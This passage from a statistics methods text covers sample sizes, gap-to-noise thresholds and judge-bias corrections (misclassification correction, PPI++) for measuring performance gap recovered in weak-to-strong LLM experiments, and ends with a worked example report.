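Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of prompts required for a chosen standard error of PGR:

n = [S(1 − S) + (1 − PGR)² W(1 − W) + PGR² C(1 − C)] / (D² × SE²)

In the narrow example, a standard error of 0.10 requires about 3,800 prompts, because the bracket is 0.377 and the denominator is 0.01 × 0.01. The wide example requires about 225 prompts for the same standard error. The table assumes a true PGR of 0.6, win rates near one half, and independent errors.

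| Gap | Prompts for a standard error of 0.20 | For 0.10 | For 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,700 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.10 | 940 | 3,800 | 15,000 |
| 0.20 | 230 | 940 | 3,700 |
| 0.40 | 56 | 225 | 890 |

A correlation of 0.5 between arms would halve these numbers. A judge that preserves only 70% of each true difference would raise the 3,800 to about 7,700. These numbers all exclude the effects of the template, the judge's biases and the training seed.

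Researchers have to guess the gap before they can use the formula, and a pilot study may mislead them. With 200 prompts, the narrow gap has a standard error of 0.05, so the true gap could easily be 0.05 when the measured gap is 0.10. That would quadruple the number of prompts needed.

Comparing two training methods can require even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between students that score 0.46 and 0.48, a study needs about 9,800 prompts if the students' errors are independent, or half as many if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

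### Should small gaps disqualify a result?

Requiring a minimum gap-to-noise ratio would stop papers from reporting PGRs like the −2.43 from GSM8K, where the gap was smaller than its standard error. Several thresholds have some basis. The last column of the table uses the approximation that the standard error of PGR is about 0.9 divided by the gap-to-noise ratio, which holds when PGR is around one half and the arms are equally noisy.

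| Gap-to-noise ratio | What it achieves | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | Fieller's 95% set becomes finite | About 0.46, but unreliable |
| 3 | Franz's minimum for the simple interval and the standard bootstrap | About 0.30 |
| 4 | Marsaglia's condition for a nearly normal ratio, and Freedman and colleagues' minimum | About 0.22 |
| 9 | A reasonably precise PGR | About 0.10 |

Four is a sensible minimum for printing PGR as a single number, though even there the interval extends more than 0.4 on either side.

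A comparable rule exists for drug trials that compare a new treatment (the student) with an established treatment (the ceiling) and a placebo (the supervisor). *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* requires the new treatment to beat the placebo and come within a set margin of the established treatment. The established treatment must also beat the placebo by more than that margin, because otherwise the trial cannot distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one.

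The objection to such a rule is that it selects favourable cases, which is partly a statistical problem. Suppose many tasks have a true gap of 0.10 and 500 prompts each. About a fifth would reach a gap-to-noise ratio of four by luck, with an average measured gap of 0.14. Part of that excess comes from supervisors that scored below their true level by chance, which also inflates the students' measured gains. On the tasks that passed, PGR would then be about 0.15 instead of 0 for students that truly gained nothing, and about 0.85 instead of 1 for students that truly matched their ceilings. More generally, Franz points out that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite, the coverage of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low. Choosing tasks on one set of prompts and measuring PGR on another removes this selection bias.

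Excluding tasks with small gaps would be a problem even with perfect measurement. The supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling on these tasks, and students may behave differently there, so an average over the remaining tasks doesn't describe them. The rule should therefore omit only the individual ratios for small-gap tasks. The paper would still report W, S and C for every task and include all tasks in the ratio of mean gains.

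### Reporting differences instead of a ratio

The main questions about a student are whether it differs from its supervisor and from its ceiling. Both can be answered without a ratio, using intervals for the differences S − W and S − C, which don't become unstable as the gap shrinks. Fieller's expression reduces to S − W when r is 0 and to S − C when r is 1. The interval for PGR therefore excludes 0 exactly when the student differs significantly from its supervisor, and excludes 1 exactly when it differs significantly from its ceiling. In the narrow example with independent errors, the student scores 0.06 above its supervisor (95% interval −0.001 to 0.121) and 0.04 below its ceiling (−0.022 to 0.102).

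PGR has an advantage when tasks use different scales, because shares of a gap are easier to compare than rating points and percentage points. It also measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved, which readers cannot tell from a six-point lead alone.

*Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* describes a compromise used in medicine. The new treatment may fall short of the established one by at most a fixed margin, commonly half or less of the effect that earlier studies found for the established treatment. With a margin of one half, the trial in effect tests whether the new treatment achieves more than half of the known benefit, which corresponds to a PGR above 0.5. Because that benefit is treated as a fixed number, the test involves only a difference. A weak-to-strong study could do the same by measuring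 the gap once on a very large set of prompts and fixing the margin before training any students. This works only if the study then uses the same judge, template and kind of prompt as the gap measurement.

A paper should always report W, S, C, the number of prompts and the correlations between arms, so that readers can calculate other statistics. Releasing the verdict on each prompt is even better.

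### Correcting the judge with human labels

The methods so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For ratings on a short scale, the risk was highest when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so a small bias more easily reaches significance.

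People can label a sample of the answers, and researchers can use those labels in two ways. The older way is the misclassification correction, which is how Lee and colleagues convert a judge's score back into a true one:

corrected win rate = (judged win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be estimated separately for each arm. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 on all three arms, but its specificity is 0.8 on the supervisor and the ceiling and 0.75 on the student. In the narrow example, the judged scores are then 0.48 for the supervisor, 0.549 for the student and 0.55 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.99. Correcting all three with a specificity of 0.8 gives 0.40, 0.499 and 0.50, which leaves PGR at 0.99. The student's score has to be corrected with the specificity of 0.75 to recover its true value of 0.46 and the true PGR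 of 0.6.

The second way, prediction-powered inference (PPI), starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

corrected score = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

If the judge's average rating is higher for all the answers than for the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, and the formula adjusts for this. A version called PPI++ estimates the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the data. It gives a poor judge a weight near zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. The misclassification correction behaves much worse with a poor judge, because it divides by a number close to zero.

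Fiedler compared the corrections on the biology questions where judges had wrongly preferred Qwen 2.5 to Gemma 3. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference, from the answer key | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
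| Misclassification correction, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates more than doubled the mistake, and the interval did not reflect this. PPI++ was the only method that clearly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. On the mathematics questions, where the judges were better, PPI++'s estimates were within about a point of the true difference of 0.3. When judges are very poor, Fiedler recommends making weaker claims instead of looking for a better formula.

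Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled answers are better or worse on average than the test answers, while the misclassification correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Labels from an older dataset are therefore risky with PPI, but labelling a random sample of each arm's test answers avoids the problem. Annotators should not choose more answers to label after seeing early results, because most PPI methods assume a fixed sampling plan (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026).

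The next table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the student's score in the narrow example. It assumes 200 labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8.

| Method | 500 judged answers | 5,000 judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Misclassification correction | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| PPI++ | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The misclassification correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same in practice on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested gave the corrected estimate a lower variance than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did give a lower variance on AlpacaEval, which is easier. The corrected intervals on Chatbot Arena were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, at least 1.8 times the whole gap in the narrow example.

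PPI++ helps more when the squared correlation between the judge's and the humans' verdicts is higher, and for this judge it is about 0.49. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from 0.4 and useless below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge. Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human labels for the method. Even with larger samples, coverage can fall slightly short of the nominal level. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), PPI with labels for 5% of the questions had coverage of about 89% for model rankings on two benchmarks of difficult questions.

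The number of human labels needed for PGR again depends on the gap. With unlimited judged answers and independent errors, a standard error of 0.10 would take about 1,900 human labels per arm in the narrow example and about 115 in the wide one. Having people label all three arms' answers to the same prompts would reduce both numbers. A modest labelling budget is therefore enough for a corrected PGR when the gap is wide, but when it is narrow, the corrected PGR still takes half as many labels as using human labels alone.

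### A worked report

According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. A full account of the narrow example fits in the table below, which assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the arms' verdicts. The supplementary checks are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Design | 500 prompts, one answer per arm, one judge, template chosen in advance |
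| Scores | W = 0.40, S = 0.46, C = 0.50 |
| Student minus supervisor | 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.10) |
| Ceiling minus student | 0.04 (−0.004 to 0.084) |
| Gap | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14), gap-to-noise ratio 4.5 |
| PGR | 0.6 (Fieller's interval 0.20 to 1.05) |
| Covered by the intervals | Prompts, sampled answers and judge re-runs |
| Flip rate over two runs | 5% |
| PGR with three templates | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 |
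| PGR with a judge from another family | 0.56 |
| PGR with three student seeds | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Human check, 200 answers per arm | Judge's net error under 3 points on each arm, with a standard error of 2.7 |

The line on what the intervals cover follows Fiedler's checklist, which includes naming the source of randomness behind each interval. The flip rate and the second judge follow Ayyagari. The human check rules out a large error but not a bias of two or three points towards the student.

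Variation across prompts, answers and judge runs gives PGR a standard error of 0.19. Including the spread across templates and seeds roughly doubles it, to about 0.37, although three templates and three seeds are too few to estimate that spread well. A paper with these results could fairly state in its abstract that the student beat its supervisor by six points (95% interval 2 to 10) with this judge and template, and that it recovered between a fifth and all of the gap. The abstract should add that using a different template or training seed changed the PGR estimate by 0.2 to 0.3.
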